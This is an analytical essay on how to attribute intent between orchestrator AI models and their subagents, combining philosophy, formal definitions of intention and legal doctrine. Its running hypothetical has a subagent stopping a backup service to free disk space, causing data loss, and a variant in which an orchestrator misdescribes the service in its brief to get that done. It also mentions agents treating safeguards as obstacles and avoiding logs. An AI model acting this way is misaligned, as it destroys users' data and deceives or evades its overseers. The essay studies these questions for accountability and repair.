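# Locating intent between orchestrator models and delegated subagents

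## Orchestrators, subagents and the difference between a means and a side effect

An orchestrator is an AI model that breaks a task into parts, assigns them to other AI agents and combines the results. Each of these agents is a subagent, and the result it is assigned to produce is its subgoal. A subagent usually has its own context, which is the text available to a model when it produces its next output. This context may therefore contain much less information than the orchestrator's about the purpose of the work, and much more about what the work involves.

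When a subagent does damage while pursuing its subgoal, the damaging step may have been part of the orchestrator's plan, the subagent's own idea, or a side effect that one of them foresaw or that neither did. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what the agents send each other, and a vocabulary for intention that mostly predates computing.

Agents of this kind run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before planning again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the outcomes back. Delegation adds one more possible action, which is to start another loop and collect what it produces. Orchestrated systems keep these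 agents in a hierarchy. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), current agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a prompt going in and a result coming out, but have trouble working as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

### A research system

The case for subagents in research is largely that they provide more context space. In June 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Anthropic's account of its own Research feature, in which subagents explore different sides of a question in parallel, each in its own context, and condense their findings for a lead agent.

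Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, set out such a system precisely. A main agent receives a question. At each step *t* it writes a thought, takes an action *a*ₜ (a web search, a page visit, a calculation) and receives an observation *o*ₜ. One of the available actions is to call a subagent with a brief, *b*. The subagent then runs through its own series of thoughts, actions and observations, starting from *b* and nothing else, and ends with a report, *r*. For the main agent the whole excursion is a single step, in which *a*ₜ is the sending of *b* and

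*o*ₜ = *r*.

The subagent cannot see the main agent's history, and the main agent sees the subagent's report but not its searches.

This handover of a task from one agent to another therefore depends heavily on the brief. Lan and colleagues require the main agent to write it as if to a new collaborator, explaining why the subtask matters to the overall question, what the main agent has established, what is still uncertain, and which directions it has already tried. With a bare instruction, they write, subagents tend to search aimlessly or go over settled facts again. SearchSwarm's briefs include the purpose of the subtask because its designers require it, since the handover mechanism would also pass on a brief that left the purpose out.

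In Lan and colleagues' system, the main agent decides which hypothesis to pursue, when to stop and how to settle conflicting reports. Subagents gather evidence, cite sources for every important conclusion, and cannot delegate further. The trained system scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, while the model they started from scored 43.4. The same model fills both roles, and they argue that the arrangement amounts to one agent managing its own context rather than several agents. If they are right, it is less obvious that the system contains two parties whose intentions could differ.

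In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide the handover further into four parts, (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*): an instruction with criteria for success, a selected context, a set of tools, and the model that will do the work. The subagent returns a short summary, any files or references it produced, and error messages if it failed. The orchestrator can only delegate or finish. It cannot run a command or edit a file, so whenever a system of this design damages a server, a subagent gave the command. If we attributed intent only to the model that gave the command, we could therefore never attribute it to the orchestrator.

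### A coding system

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes how Claude Code, the company's programming tool, delegates work. If a programmer asks it to find out why a test fails, the model in the main conversation compares the job with short descriptions of the available subagents, picks one and writes it a message summarising the task. The subagent starts with that message, its own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not receive the earlier conversation or the files that the main model has read. When it finishes, it sends back a final report, while its commands and their output remain in its own transcript, the stored record of what it did. A "fork" is a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, but it also returns only its result.

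Subagents inherit permissions more readily than knowledge. By default, a subagent uses the main conversation's permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need a human's approval. If that mode skips approval prompts, the subagent skips them too, even if its own definition specifies a stricter mode. It also receives most of the main conversation's tools, but Claude Code withholds the tool for asking the user questions from all subagents except forks. Without that tool, a subagent that is unsure whether it may stop a service can trigger a permission prompt, if the mode has any, but it can't ask the user directly.

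Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, is similar. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, its subagents inherit the sandbox policy, which limits what an agent's commands can reach, and any permission changes the user has made during the session. If an action needs a new approval and the system cannot request one, the action fails and the orchestrator receives the error. How the orchestrator responds to that error can be informative about its plan. Reid and colleagues recommend that a delegated agent generally hold only a subset of its parent's permissions. Both products let users narrow what a subagent can do, but their defaults are closer to copying the parent's permissions.

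Subagents can have their own subagents. By default, Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation, and Codex allows one. When there are several layers, the agent at the bottom works from a brief written by an agent that was itself working from a brief. Each agent then sends a summary of its work to the agent above it. Claude Code marks every report as a subagent's output and adds that any approval claimed in it does not carry the user's authority. But an orchestrator can still learn from a report that a job is done without learning how the subagent did it.

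### The backup case

Suppose a software team runs a nightly build, an automatic process that assembles and tests its program. The build has been failing because a server is short of disk space. The team tells an orchestrator to make the build pass, and the orchestrator assigns a subagent to free 200 GB on the server. The subagent finds plenty of old files to delete, but the backup service has them locked. It stops the service, deletes the files and reports that the space is free. The build passes, but nobody restarts the service, and when a disk fails seven days later the team loses a week of data.

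The step to examine is stopping the service, and the harm is the lost data. Most confusion about intent in such cases starts when people conflate the two, which is easy to do.

An agent's end is the result it is working towards. The orchestrator's end is a passing build, and the subagent's is 200 GB of free space. A means is a step an agent takes because it helps bring about the end. A side effect is a result of the agent's action that does nothing for the end, whether or not the agent foresaw it. A rough test is whether the plan would still work without the event. Without the stop, the files would have stayed locked and the subagent would have failed, so the stop was its means. The subagent would have freed the 200 GB even if the data had survived, so the data loss was a side effect.

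Jeremy Bentham drew this distinction in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of producing it was part of what moved the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person saw that it was likely but was not moved by that prospect. He illustrated this with the death of King William II of England, whom Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt, varying only Tyrrel's state of mind. If Tyrrel never thought of hitting the king, the death was unintentional. If he aimed at the stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king and shot anyway, it was obliquely intentional. If he killed the king in order to rob the body, it was directly intentional, because it was a means to the robbery.

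Because states of mind are hard to inspect, the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention is more useful here. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes three roles that an intention plays. Someone who intends a result has to work out how to get it, rejects plans that conflict with it, and tracks progress and adjusts until the effort succeeds. Bratman compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber wants to kill the children in a school to break the enemy's morale. The strategic bomber wants to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the bombing will also destroy the school beside it and kill the children. Only the terror bomber has to work out how to make sure that the children die, and only he must reject a troop movement that would cause the town to evacuate them. If the children moved, only he would follow them. Bentham would call the deaths intentional in both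 cases, though only obliquely so in the strategic bomber's, whereas Bratman holds that the strategic bomber does not intend them.

The same marks apply to the server. If the backup service restarts by itself before the subagent has deleted anything, a subagent that intends to stop the service will work on stopping it again. It will also reject any plan that needs the service running. But if a colleague has copied the week's data to another machine, the subagent will do nothing about the copy, because it was never trying to cause the loss of the data.

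It seems fair to call stopping the backup service intended, since the subagent chose that action and performed it, even though it needed only the locks released, not the backups stopped. Saying that it intended only to release the locks, and that everything else was a side effect, is the kind of move that Philippa Foot showed in 1967 can go badly wrong. Her cavers, trapped behind a man stuck in the exit, can hardly blow him up and say that they intended only to break him into pieces, not to kill him. Whether the subagent also intended to leave the data unprotected depends on whether the protection itself was an obstacle to its task. In the backup case it was not. A service's function would be an obstacle if, for example, the service kept a log of agents' actions and the agent wanted no log.

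Nobody designed this vocabulary for software. Reid and colleagues use "planning" for outputs that people would associate with planning if a human produced them, and they state that they do not mean to imply human-like understanding or intent. Bratman's marks are mostly compatible with that caution because they can be read as claims about conduct, such as what an agent retries, what it rejects and when it stops. Researchers have also proposed formal definitions of intent, which depend on what one counts as a single agent.

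### Four variants

The backup case, like the bare report of Tyrrel's shot, is underdescribed, because it leaves out what each agent knew and planned. Four ways of filling in those details give different answers about the intent behind the same stopped service.

| Variant | The orchestrator | The subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Named step | Tells the subagent to stop the backup service and delete the files | Knows what the service does |
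| Foreseen step | Asks for 200 GB by any method, expecting the subagent to stop the backup service | Knows what the service does |
| Knowing subagent | Asks for 200 GB, with no idea what the service does | Knows what the service does |
| Shared ignorance | Asks for 200 GB, with no idea what the service does | Sees only an unfamiliar process that locks files |

If the orchestrator tells the subagent to stop the service, the stop is a means in the orchestrator's plan, which the subagent then adopts. If only the subagent knows what the service does, the stop is a means only in the subagent's plan. The lost data is a side effect in both cases, and whether either model foresaw it depends on whether that model considered that the server had no backups.

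The case is odder when neither the subagent nor the orchestrator knows that stopping the process will disable a backup. The subagent still stops the process on purpose, to get at the files, but neither agent intends disabling the backup as a means, and neither foresees the loss.

The foreseen step is the hardest of the four to classify. The orchestrator does not stop the service itself, so the stop does not seem to be a step that it takes. But the stop is not a side effect either, because it contributes substantially to the orchestrator's goal. Bentham would ask whether the prospect of the stop was part of why the orchestrator delegated. It may have delegated because a subagent would do what it would not do itself, or it may have been willing to delegate anyway and equally content with another method. Its brief could read "free 200 GB" in both situations, and also with a knowing subagent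 or under shared ignorance, so we cannot distinguish these cases from the brief alone.

The answer affects what the team should do next. An agent that knowingly disables a safeguard to reach its goal is treating protections as obstacles. Explaining what the service does will not help, because the agent already knows. If the team blocks only that command, Bratman's third mark implies that the agent will look for another route. The team has to change the goals and training of whichever agent formed the plan. Until then, it needs limits that the agent cannot lift and someone to watch the agent.

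Carelessness calls for a milder response. Anthropic warned in August 2026 that agents may take instructions literally and pursue them at the expense of broader aims. Its example was an order to buy new shoes, which has unstated limits on size and budget. "Free 200 GB" has unstated limits too. Information does help in this case, such as a mention of the backups in the brief, a clear name on the service, or a rule to find out what a process does before stopping it.

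A remedy can also fail because it targets the wrong agent. If the orchestrator planned to stop the service, replacing the subagent achieves little, since the orchestrator can send the same brief to the next one. If the subagent came up with the idea, retraining the orchestrator leaves every later subagent just as free to do the same.

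## How the test for intention changes with what counts as one agent

We can treat the orchestrator and the subagent in the backup case as two agents, each with its own plan, or treat them as a single agent and ask what it intended. Formal definitions of intention let us work out what difference this choice makes. They also require other modelling choices, some of which matter just as much.

The definitions share a thought experiment, which supposes that a result the agent brought about had been guaranteed anyway. If some other action would then have been just as good for the agent, the agent intended the result. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which he knew would burn. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway,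 but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended the payment but not the loss of the car.

### Two formal definitions

The earlier definition, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), starts from the agent's own beliefs about the world. A causal model *M* is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and a context *c* sets the values that come from outside the model. The agent may be unsure which model and context are correct, so it gives each pair a probability, Pr(*M*, *c*). It also has a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to every complete outcome.

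Suppose that the agent does *a*, and let REF(*a*) be a reference set, meaning the alternative actions with which we compare *a*. The agent intends to affect a set of variables *O* if *O* is part (or all) of some set *O*′ that meets two conditions. The first is

Σ Pr(*M*, *c*) · *u*(*a*) ≤ max Σ Pr(*M*, *c*) · *u*(*a*′, *O*′ₐ)

Both sums run over every combination of *M* and *c* that the agent considers possible, and the maximum is over every action *a*′ in REF(*a*). On the left, *u*(*a*) is the utility of the world that results from doing *a*. On the right, *u*(*a*′, *O*′ₐ) is the utility of a world in which the agent does *a*′ instead, but the variables in *O*′ still take the values that *a* would have given them. The second condition is that *O*′ is minimal, meaning that no smaller set drawn from it, including the empty set, satisfies the inequality.

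The test uses the larger set *O*′ to handle agents with several reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If either were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so testing one death at a time would imply that he intended neither. Guaranteeing both deaths removes his reason to plant it. Minimality excludes bystanders such as a waiter, because guaranteeing the deaths of Rufus and Sibella is already enough to remove that reason.

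To intend a particular value of a variable, and not only to affect the variable, the agent must also consider that value possible, and no other value it considers possible can have a higher expected utility. If a patient dies in a risky operation, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death.

Ward and colleagues keep the inequality but replace that last clause, because it gives the wrong result in some cases. For example, a recommender system might earn its reward whenever a user keeps watching. It does best when the user falls asleep with the app open, which it cannot influence. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends the watching only when the user is asleep, and not when it has served something addictive, which is backwards.

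Their own definition concerns policies. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's decision for each thing it might observe, and a setting *e* is one way that everything left to chance could turn out. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of *O* in setting *e* if, for some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set REF(π),

E(Σ*U* | π) ≤ E(Σ*U* | π̂, with *Y* as under π in *W*)

Here E is an expected value and Σ*U* is the sum of the agent's utilities. *Y* is a set of variables that includes *O*. For each variable in *Y*, *W* lists the settings in which we hold that variable at the value π would have produced, and *e* must be among the settings listed for *O*. Again, nothing smaller than *Y* and *W* may satisfy the inequality. If the backup service crashes by itself on some nights and a subagent stops it on the others, the subagent intentionally causes the stop only on those other nights.

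Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend a result only if its causal model contains a path from its decision, through that result, to something it values. Their definition covers a single decision by a single agent, so to apply it to an orchestrator and its subagent, we have to treat them as choosing one joint policy.

### The backup case in numbers

Let *S* = 1 if the backup service is stopped, and *C* = 1 if someone gives the command to delete the old files. The space is free (*F* = 1) only if both are 1, and the build passes (*B* = 1) if the space is free. The orchestrator's utility rises by 10 if the build passes and falls by 1 if it delegates. The subagent's utility rises by 5 if the space is freed and falls by 0.5 if it stops the service. If nobody is uncertain about any of this, we can omit the probabilities from the test.

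The subagent stopped the service and deleted the files, which is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. Its alternative is to give the delete command without stopping the service, which is worth 0 because the files are locked. If the service had already been stopped, the same alternative would have been worth 5. Since 4.5 ≤ 5, the first condition holds for *S*. The only smaller set is the empty one, which leaves the alternative at 0, less than 4.5, so *S* is minimal and the subagent intended the stop. Guaranteeing the loss of the data instead would leave the files locked and the alternative at 0, so the loss is a side effect.

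The orchestrator got 10 − 1 = 9 by delegating and would have got 0 by not delegating. If the service had already been stopped, not delegating would still have been worth 0, because nobody would have deleted the files. The orchestrator would still have delegated, so on this simple test it did not intend the stop.

For the pair, the value of the build minus both costs is 8.5. If the service had already been stopped, the pair could have skipped that step and kept 9, so the pair intended the stop. The last row of the table covers a variation on the case.

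| Agent | What it did | Alternative | Worth as things stood | Worth if the service was already stopped | Intended the stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent | Stop and delete: 4.5 | Delete only | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Delegate: 9 | Do not delegate | 0 | 0 | No |
| The pair | Delegate, stop and delete: 8.5 | Delegate and delete only | −1 | 9 | Yes |
| Orchestrator choosing between subagents | Pick the one that stops services: 9 | Pick a cautious one | −1 | 9 | Yes |

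The stop is therefore part of the subagent's plan and of the pair's plan, but not of the orchestrator's. Whether the stop was intended depends on what counts as the agent, even though the events on the server are the same in each case.

The orchestrator's verdict is less secure than the other two because the table guarantees only one result at a time, whereas both published definitions also allow sets of results. Suppose the orchestrator foresaw the stop, so that *S* and *C* both appear in its causal model. If both are guaranteed, the files disappear without any delegation, the build passes, and not delegating is worth 10, which beats 9. Neither *S* nor *C* is enough alone, so the set is minimal. Under the full definitions, an orchestrator that foresees the stop therefore intends it, much as Louis intends both deaths.

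This result depends on giving the delete command its own variable. If we fold the command into the act of delegating, we can no longer guarantee it separately, and the test again attributes no intention to the orchestrator. The results for the subagent and the pair are the same either way.

The analysis changes if the orchestrator doesn't know that a service is in the way. In its causal model, a delete command is enough to free the space. Guaranteeing *C* alone makes delegation pointless, so a set that also contains *S* is never minimal. The model also has no path from the stopped service to the passing build, so Ward and colleagues' theorem rules out intention. The verdict in the table therefore holds for an orchestrator that doesn't know about the service, but is doubtful for one that foresaw the stop.

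If the pair's utility adds the subagent's 5 for freed space to the orchestrator's 10, the pair's total becomes 13.5, and the pair still intends the stop but no longer intends the passing build. Guaranteeing the build alone is worth at most 10, which is not enough. Guaranteeing the freed space secures both rewards, so any set that adds the build to it is not minimal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner met the same problem with a student who values both good grades and the job they lead to, and who turns out not to intend to get the job. They repair it by giving the satisfaction of good grades its own variable, but for the pair it seems better not to count the subgoal twice.

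### If the orchestrator chose its subagent for this

The comparison changes if the orchestrator could have used a cautious subagent that leaves running services alone, but picked this one because it has a record of stopping them. We then compare the two subagents, rather than comparing delegation with doing nothing.

With the cautious subagent, the files stay locked and the orchestrator gets −1, because it loses 1 for delegating. If the service had already been stopped, the cautious subagent would have deleted the files too, and the orchestrator would have got 9, the same as it actually got. A tie satisfies the inequality, and the alternative yields only −1 when nothing is guaranteed, so *S* is minimal. The orchestrator therefore intended the stop, and this time we do not need to guarantee the delete command as well.

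Knowing the subagent's record is not enough for this verdict. Suppose the cautious subagent would have found the space elsewhere, but costs 1.5 instead of 1. Choosing it is worth 8.5 whether or not the service was already stopped, which is less than 9. The orchestrator therefore chose the other subagent over the cautious one to save money, and the stop was no part of its reason.

All this depends on the reference set including the cautious subagent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intent depends on the reference set, and give an example where this seems right. Someone can save Tom and Jim but ruin a nice pair of shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. The person saves George. Compared only with doing nothing, the person intended to save George. Once we add the more admirable option of saving two people, the person also intended to spare the shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner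 suggest including the default action and whatever society regards as the moral choice. Choosing a cautious subagent, where one was available, is a reasonable candidate for the moral choice, and leaving it out would make the careful selection of a reckless subagent look innocent.

### What counts as an agent

So far we have chosen freely where to draw the boundary around an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to find it by experiment. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A mouse that heads right because the cheese is usually there is an agent, since it would head left if it learned that the cheese had moved there. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

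The method pairs every ordinary variable in a causal model with a second variable, called a mechanism, that describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the system learn of the change, and records which other mechanisms respond. Suppose a variable's mechanism adapts to changes in some result. If it still adapts when the result has no further effects, but stops adapting when the variable itself has no effects, then the variable is a decision and the result is valued for its own sake. Decisions that connect to the same valued result belong to one agent.

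In the backup case, an experimenter could move the nightly build to another machine, so that space on this server no longer affects it, and tell both models. If the subagent keeps adapting its methods to free up space, it values the space itself. Its decisions then connect to the space and the orchestrator's to the build, so the method counts two agents. If the subagent stops because the build no longer needs the space, it values what the orchestrator values, and the method counts them as one agent.

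Either result is possible with the same underlying model. If the brief said only "free 200 GB", the subagent can't tell why news of the build matters, and it will probably carry on. If the brief explained the purpose, as Lan and colleagues require in their research system, the subagent may well stop. So the boundary can move depending on how the brief is worded.

Kenton and colleagues' method sometimes merges agents that they think should be separate. When a human and a robot share a utility, it assigns all the decisions to one agent, which they call a mistake and hope to fix. They also describe a case where it is accurate to count either one agent or two, depending on how detailed the model is. In a common kind of reinforcement learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of this system has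 two agents, an actor whose goal is a high score from the critic and a critic whose goal is accurate predictions. A coarser model that leaves out the critic's advice has one agent, whose goal is reward. The usual single-agent analysis shows that the system has an incentive to influence the world to get reward only when it is applied to the coarser model.

An orchestrator and its subagent resemble the actor and critic in this respect. Kenton and colleagues state that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the model includes, and that the level of detail may affect whether the method finds any agents. So their method does not determine the agent boundary here, but it shows what evidence would favor one boundary over another and, once we have chosen the variables, rules out some boundaries.

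The test can also put the boundary of an agent somewhere unexpected. A trained policy that can no longer learn will generally fail it, because the policy does not respond when the effects of its actions change, but the policy and its training process together pass. By this test, a subagent that stops every service it meets, whatever anyone tells it, would not be an agent, although the subagent and its training process together might be.

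### Measuring intention by chances

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, avoid utilities altogether. They ask how close an agent's policy came to the one that would have made an event most likely. Their intention quotient is

ρ = (*P* − *P*ₘᵢₙ) / (*P*ₘₐₓ − *P*ₘᵢₙ)

where *P* is the probability of the event under the agent's actual policy, and *P*ₘₐₓ and *P*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a chosen comparison set could have produced. The difference *P*ₘₐₓ − *P*ₘᵢₙ is the scope of agency, which measures how much the agent could affect the event at all. A high quotient counts as evidence of intention only if the scope is also large enough.

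A driving simulation in *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) shows how the quotient and the scope work together. A car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road while a truck blocks the view. The program driving the car would hit pedestrians whenever it had an opportunity. On the original sequence, the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, too low to conclude anything. With 20 added variations in visibility, road conditions and pedestrian behaviour, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, and the method reported evidence of intention. For a reckless driver that ignored pedestrians, the quotient settled around 0.53, between the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, and the method reached no verdict even after 100 sequences.

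When the quotient is calculated for the orchestrator, the subagent's habits count as part of the environment. Suppose the orchestrator could have made the stop certain by ordering it, or impossible by not delegating, and that ordinary subagents stop the service in 30 per cent of such jobs. An orchestrator that delegates to one of them has a quotient of 0.3. If it picks a subagent that stops the service in 95 per cent of jobs, its quotient is 0.95, whether it picked that subagent for its record or for its price. The counterfactual definitions, unlike the quotient, can distinguish between these two reasons.

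The test has the same trouble with side effects. Suppose the server's disk has a 90 per cent chance of failing within a week, and we compare only policies that leave the backed-up data itself alone. Stopping the backup service then raises the chance of losing data from 0 to 0.9, and no other policy raises it further. The quotient for losing the data is 1, with a scope of 0.9, which counts as strong evidence that the subagent intended the loss, even though the loss did nothing for its goal. The test would also wrongly count the deaths that Bratman's strategic bomber foresees as intended.

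Cano Córdoba concedes that, because the method does not model beliefs, it cannot distinguish a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 from a car that speeds on purpose. He argues that this matters less for accountability, since other road users face the same danger either way. That is fair when deciding whether a system is safe to use, but less helpful when deciding whether to repair the car's vision or its goals, which is much like deciding whether to inform a subagent or retrain it. The quotient seems most useful as a first filter for finding conduct that deserves the closer counterfactual test.

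### How finely to divide a means from its harm

The problem of closeness is that if an agent may describe its means as narrowly as it likes, almost any harm can count as a side effect. In Foot's standard example, cavers who blow up a man stuck in the exit would claim to intend only that he be in pieces, not that he die.

The formal definitions have the same problem, because whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on how the model's variables are chosen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a runaway trolley heading for five people. Pulling a lever diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting a man will stop it before it reaches the five. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the person who pulls the lever intended to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner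 think the single variable is appropriate when the person cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him.

The subagent's intentions also depend on which variables we choose. Suppose we use separate variables for whether the backup service is stopped, whether the locks are released, and whether backups have ceased. Stopping the service causes the other two, but only releasing the locks leads to free space. The subagent therefore intended to stop the service and release the locks, and the end of backups was a side effect. If we instead use one variable, "backup service off", for all three, the subagent intended all three. Neither definition determines which of these causal models to use.

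Some of Kenton and colleagues' advice on choosing variables helps a little. Two variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one excludes a value of the other, and it should be clear how to change each of them. Separate variables are legitimate here because an administrator could release the locks while the service kept running, and another service could take over the backups. It is much harder to say what leaving the caver in pieces but alive would mean, which suggests a single variable and an intention to kill him. The rule won't settle every case, though, since hitting a man with a trolley and killing him are also logically independent.

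Both definitions make intention relative to the agent's own model of the world, and a subagent that sees only an unfamiliar process locking files has no variable for backups in that model. A subagent that knows what the service does may still represent it either as a backup service or as a process locking files, and its wording in a transcript is weak evidence of which. Where the harm is this close to the means, it seems wiser to also ask whether the agent foresaw the harm and went ahead. Ward and colleagues' definition does not cover this, because they deliberately define only direct intent, which excludes even near-certain side effects.

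### Models that do not maximise a clear utility

Both definitions assume that an agent picks the available option it values most, and they give odd results when it doesn't. Suppose the subagent knew of 200 GB of unlocked temporary files, which it could have deleted for the full 5, but stopped the backup service for 4.5 instead. An alternative is then better than what it did before we guarantee anything. The empty set therefore satisfies the inequality and no larger set is minimal, so under the definitions the subagent intended nothing by stopping the service. Yet it plainly stopped the service to access the locked files. Removing the temporary files from the reference set restores that verdict, but our only reason for removing them is that we already know which verdict we want.

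Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, because it is hard to examine the causal models that real AI systems use. It needs no utilities either. Let Γ stand for the system under study, viewed as something that produces a policy for any version of its environment. If *M* is the actual environment and *M*′ is the same environment with some results guaranteed, the system behaviourally intends those results when

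Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*′)

and no smaller set of results would change its policy. They prove that this agrees with their main definition if the system always chooses optimally, whatever the environment, and abandons an alternative only for something strictly better.

The behavioural test works well on some systems whose goals nobody knows in advance. One game-playing program learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where a coin always lay during training. When researchers placed the coin in front of it, it kept running to the end, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there.

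The results are less clear for language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they repeated the request and added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, a naive reading of the definition implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In that case, they allow that the teaching may have been intentional.

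We could make the same mistake in the backup case. If we tell the subagent that the backup service is already stopped, it may skip that step as unnecessary, or it may halt and raise an alarm because we have just reminded it that backups matter. Its behaviour changes either way, but only the first change is evidence that it intended the stop. A better intervention would be to tell the subagent that the files are no longer locked, which guarantees what it needs without mentioning backups. If it then deletes the files and leaves the service running, it had been stopping the service to release the locks. If it stops the service anyway, it may be following a habit or have wanted the service off for some other reason.

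## The view that the orchestrator used the subagent as its means

Under the formal definitions, the stopped backup service is easy to attribute to the subagent. It can be attributed to the orchestrator only if the orchestrator foresaw the stop or picked its subagent for that purpose. There is still a good case for looking to the orchestrator first, since a subagent exists only because an orchestrator called it. In SearchSwarm, calling a subagent is just another action the orchestrator can take, like a web search.

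Capps, in a University of Chicago dissertation, gives a human parallel. Peter programs a drone to take Violet's wallet. He never touches the wallet, but he commits theft, because a person can commit a crime by means of an instrument. If a subagent is like the drone, we can infer very little about whose plan the command served from the fact that the subagent issued it on the server.

Bratman's marks of intention also favour the orchestrator when we apply them to the whole task. A subagent that fails to free the space reports the failure and is finished. The orchestrator can then send another one, or give up on this server and try something else, so persistence across several subagents belongs to the orchestrator's plan. Usually this persistence shows only that the orchestrator was committed to freeing the space. It would suggest a commitment to stopping the service if one subagent had reported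 that nobody should stop it and the orchestrator had then given the same job to another.

But a subagent, unlike a drone with a fixed program, chooses its method, and lawyers usually give great weight to another person's choice. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, describes a driver who takes a car with bald tyres and bad brakes over a mountain road in winter, skids and kills a hitchhiker. The death also required a rainstorm, a sudden freeze and the hitchhiker's presence. Each requirement made the death less likely, but none reduces the driver's blame in our eyes, as it would if the death had depended on another person's decision. Kadish traces the difference to a conviction that human actions cause things and are not themselves caused. He doubts that it is rationally defensible, but thinks it runs deep in the law.

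Predictability is one reason to think the subagent's choice is more like the freeze than like another person's decision. Anthropic found that copies of a model in similar situations act much more alike than people do. In one trial, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. An orchestrator that runs on the same model as its subagent may be able to predict quite well what the subagent will do about locked files. However, Anthropic's agents had nearly the same context, and an orchestrator and its subagent usually do not.

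Predictability does not settle who is liable, either. In an example from the philosopher Blomberg, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer puts the chance that Omar will kill Mouzone at 0.8, and Omar does kill him. Blomberg knows of no legal system in which Stringer would be liable, because Omar decided freely. Yet Stringer plainly intended the death. A person can intend a result without being legally liable for it, so we can't infer intent from liability alone.

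### Innocent agency

The law treats an intermediary differently if they do not know they are carrying out a crime. Suppose a traveller points to a stranger's suitcase, says it is hers and asks a porter to carry it to her car. The traveller is guilty of theft, but the porter is not, because he does not know the suitcase belongs to someone else. This doctrine, called innocent agency, appears in section 2.06(2)(a) of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a template for criminal statutes. Under that section, a person is accountable for someone else's conduct if she causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in it and herself has the state of mind that the offence requires.

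*Innocent Agency and Causation* (Williams, 1992) explains that the doctrine makes the instigator, here the traveller, the perpetrator. She is not the porter's accomplice, because the porter committed no crime. The Californian decision in *People v. Austin* lists cases in which courts applied the doctrine to burglary, theft, forgery and murder.

In all four variants of the backup case, the orchestrator knows no more than the subagent, so none is a case of innocent agency. Suppose, in a fifth variant, that the orchestrator has read the server's documentation and knows that the process locking the files is the backup service. In its brief, it calls the service "a leftover process" and tells the subagent to stop it and delete the files. The subagent means to stop the process, just as the porter means to carry the suitcase, but only the orchestrator knows that this will end the backups. This is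 the clearest case for the view, and an orchestrator can easily produce it because it writes the brief.

An orchestrator could meet some of the doctrine's conditions. The Code's minimum test of causation is whether the result would have occurred without the person's conduct, and the stop would not have occurred without the handover. The subagent's innocence may be easier to establish than the porter's, because we can read everything in its context. The orchestrator's state of mind is harder to establish. The Code defines acting purposely as having a result as one's "conscious object", and acting knowingly as being aware that the result is practically certain. We can look for Bratman's marks in what an orchestrator does, but finding them won't show whether anything about it is conscious.

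Other conditions have no counterpart. The Code defines a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an act as a bodily movement. An orchestrator cannot be guilty of anything under these definitions, so we can borrow only the structure of the doctrine.

Lawyers who mainly want to hold someone responsible for the damage can avoid the question of intent. Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) reports a proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to treat AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated dogs. The proposal sorts systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them, as an owner answers for a dog. That may be a sensible way to decide who pays for the lost week of data, but the software team would still need to know which agent to fix.

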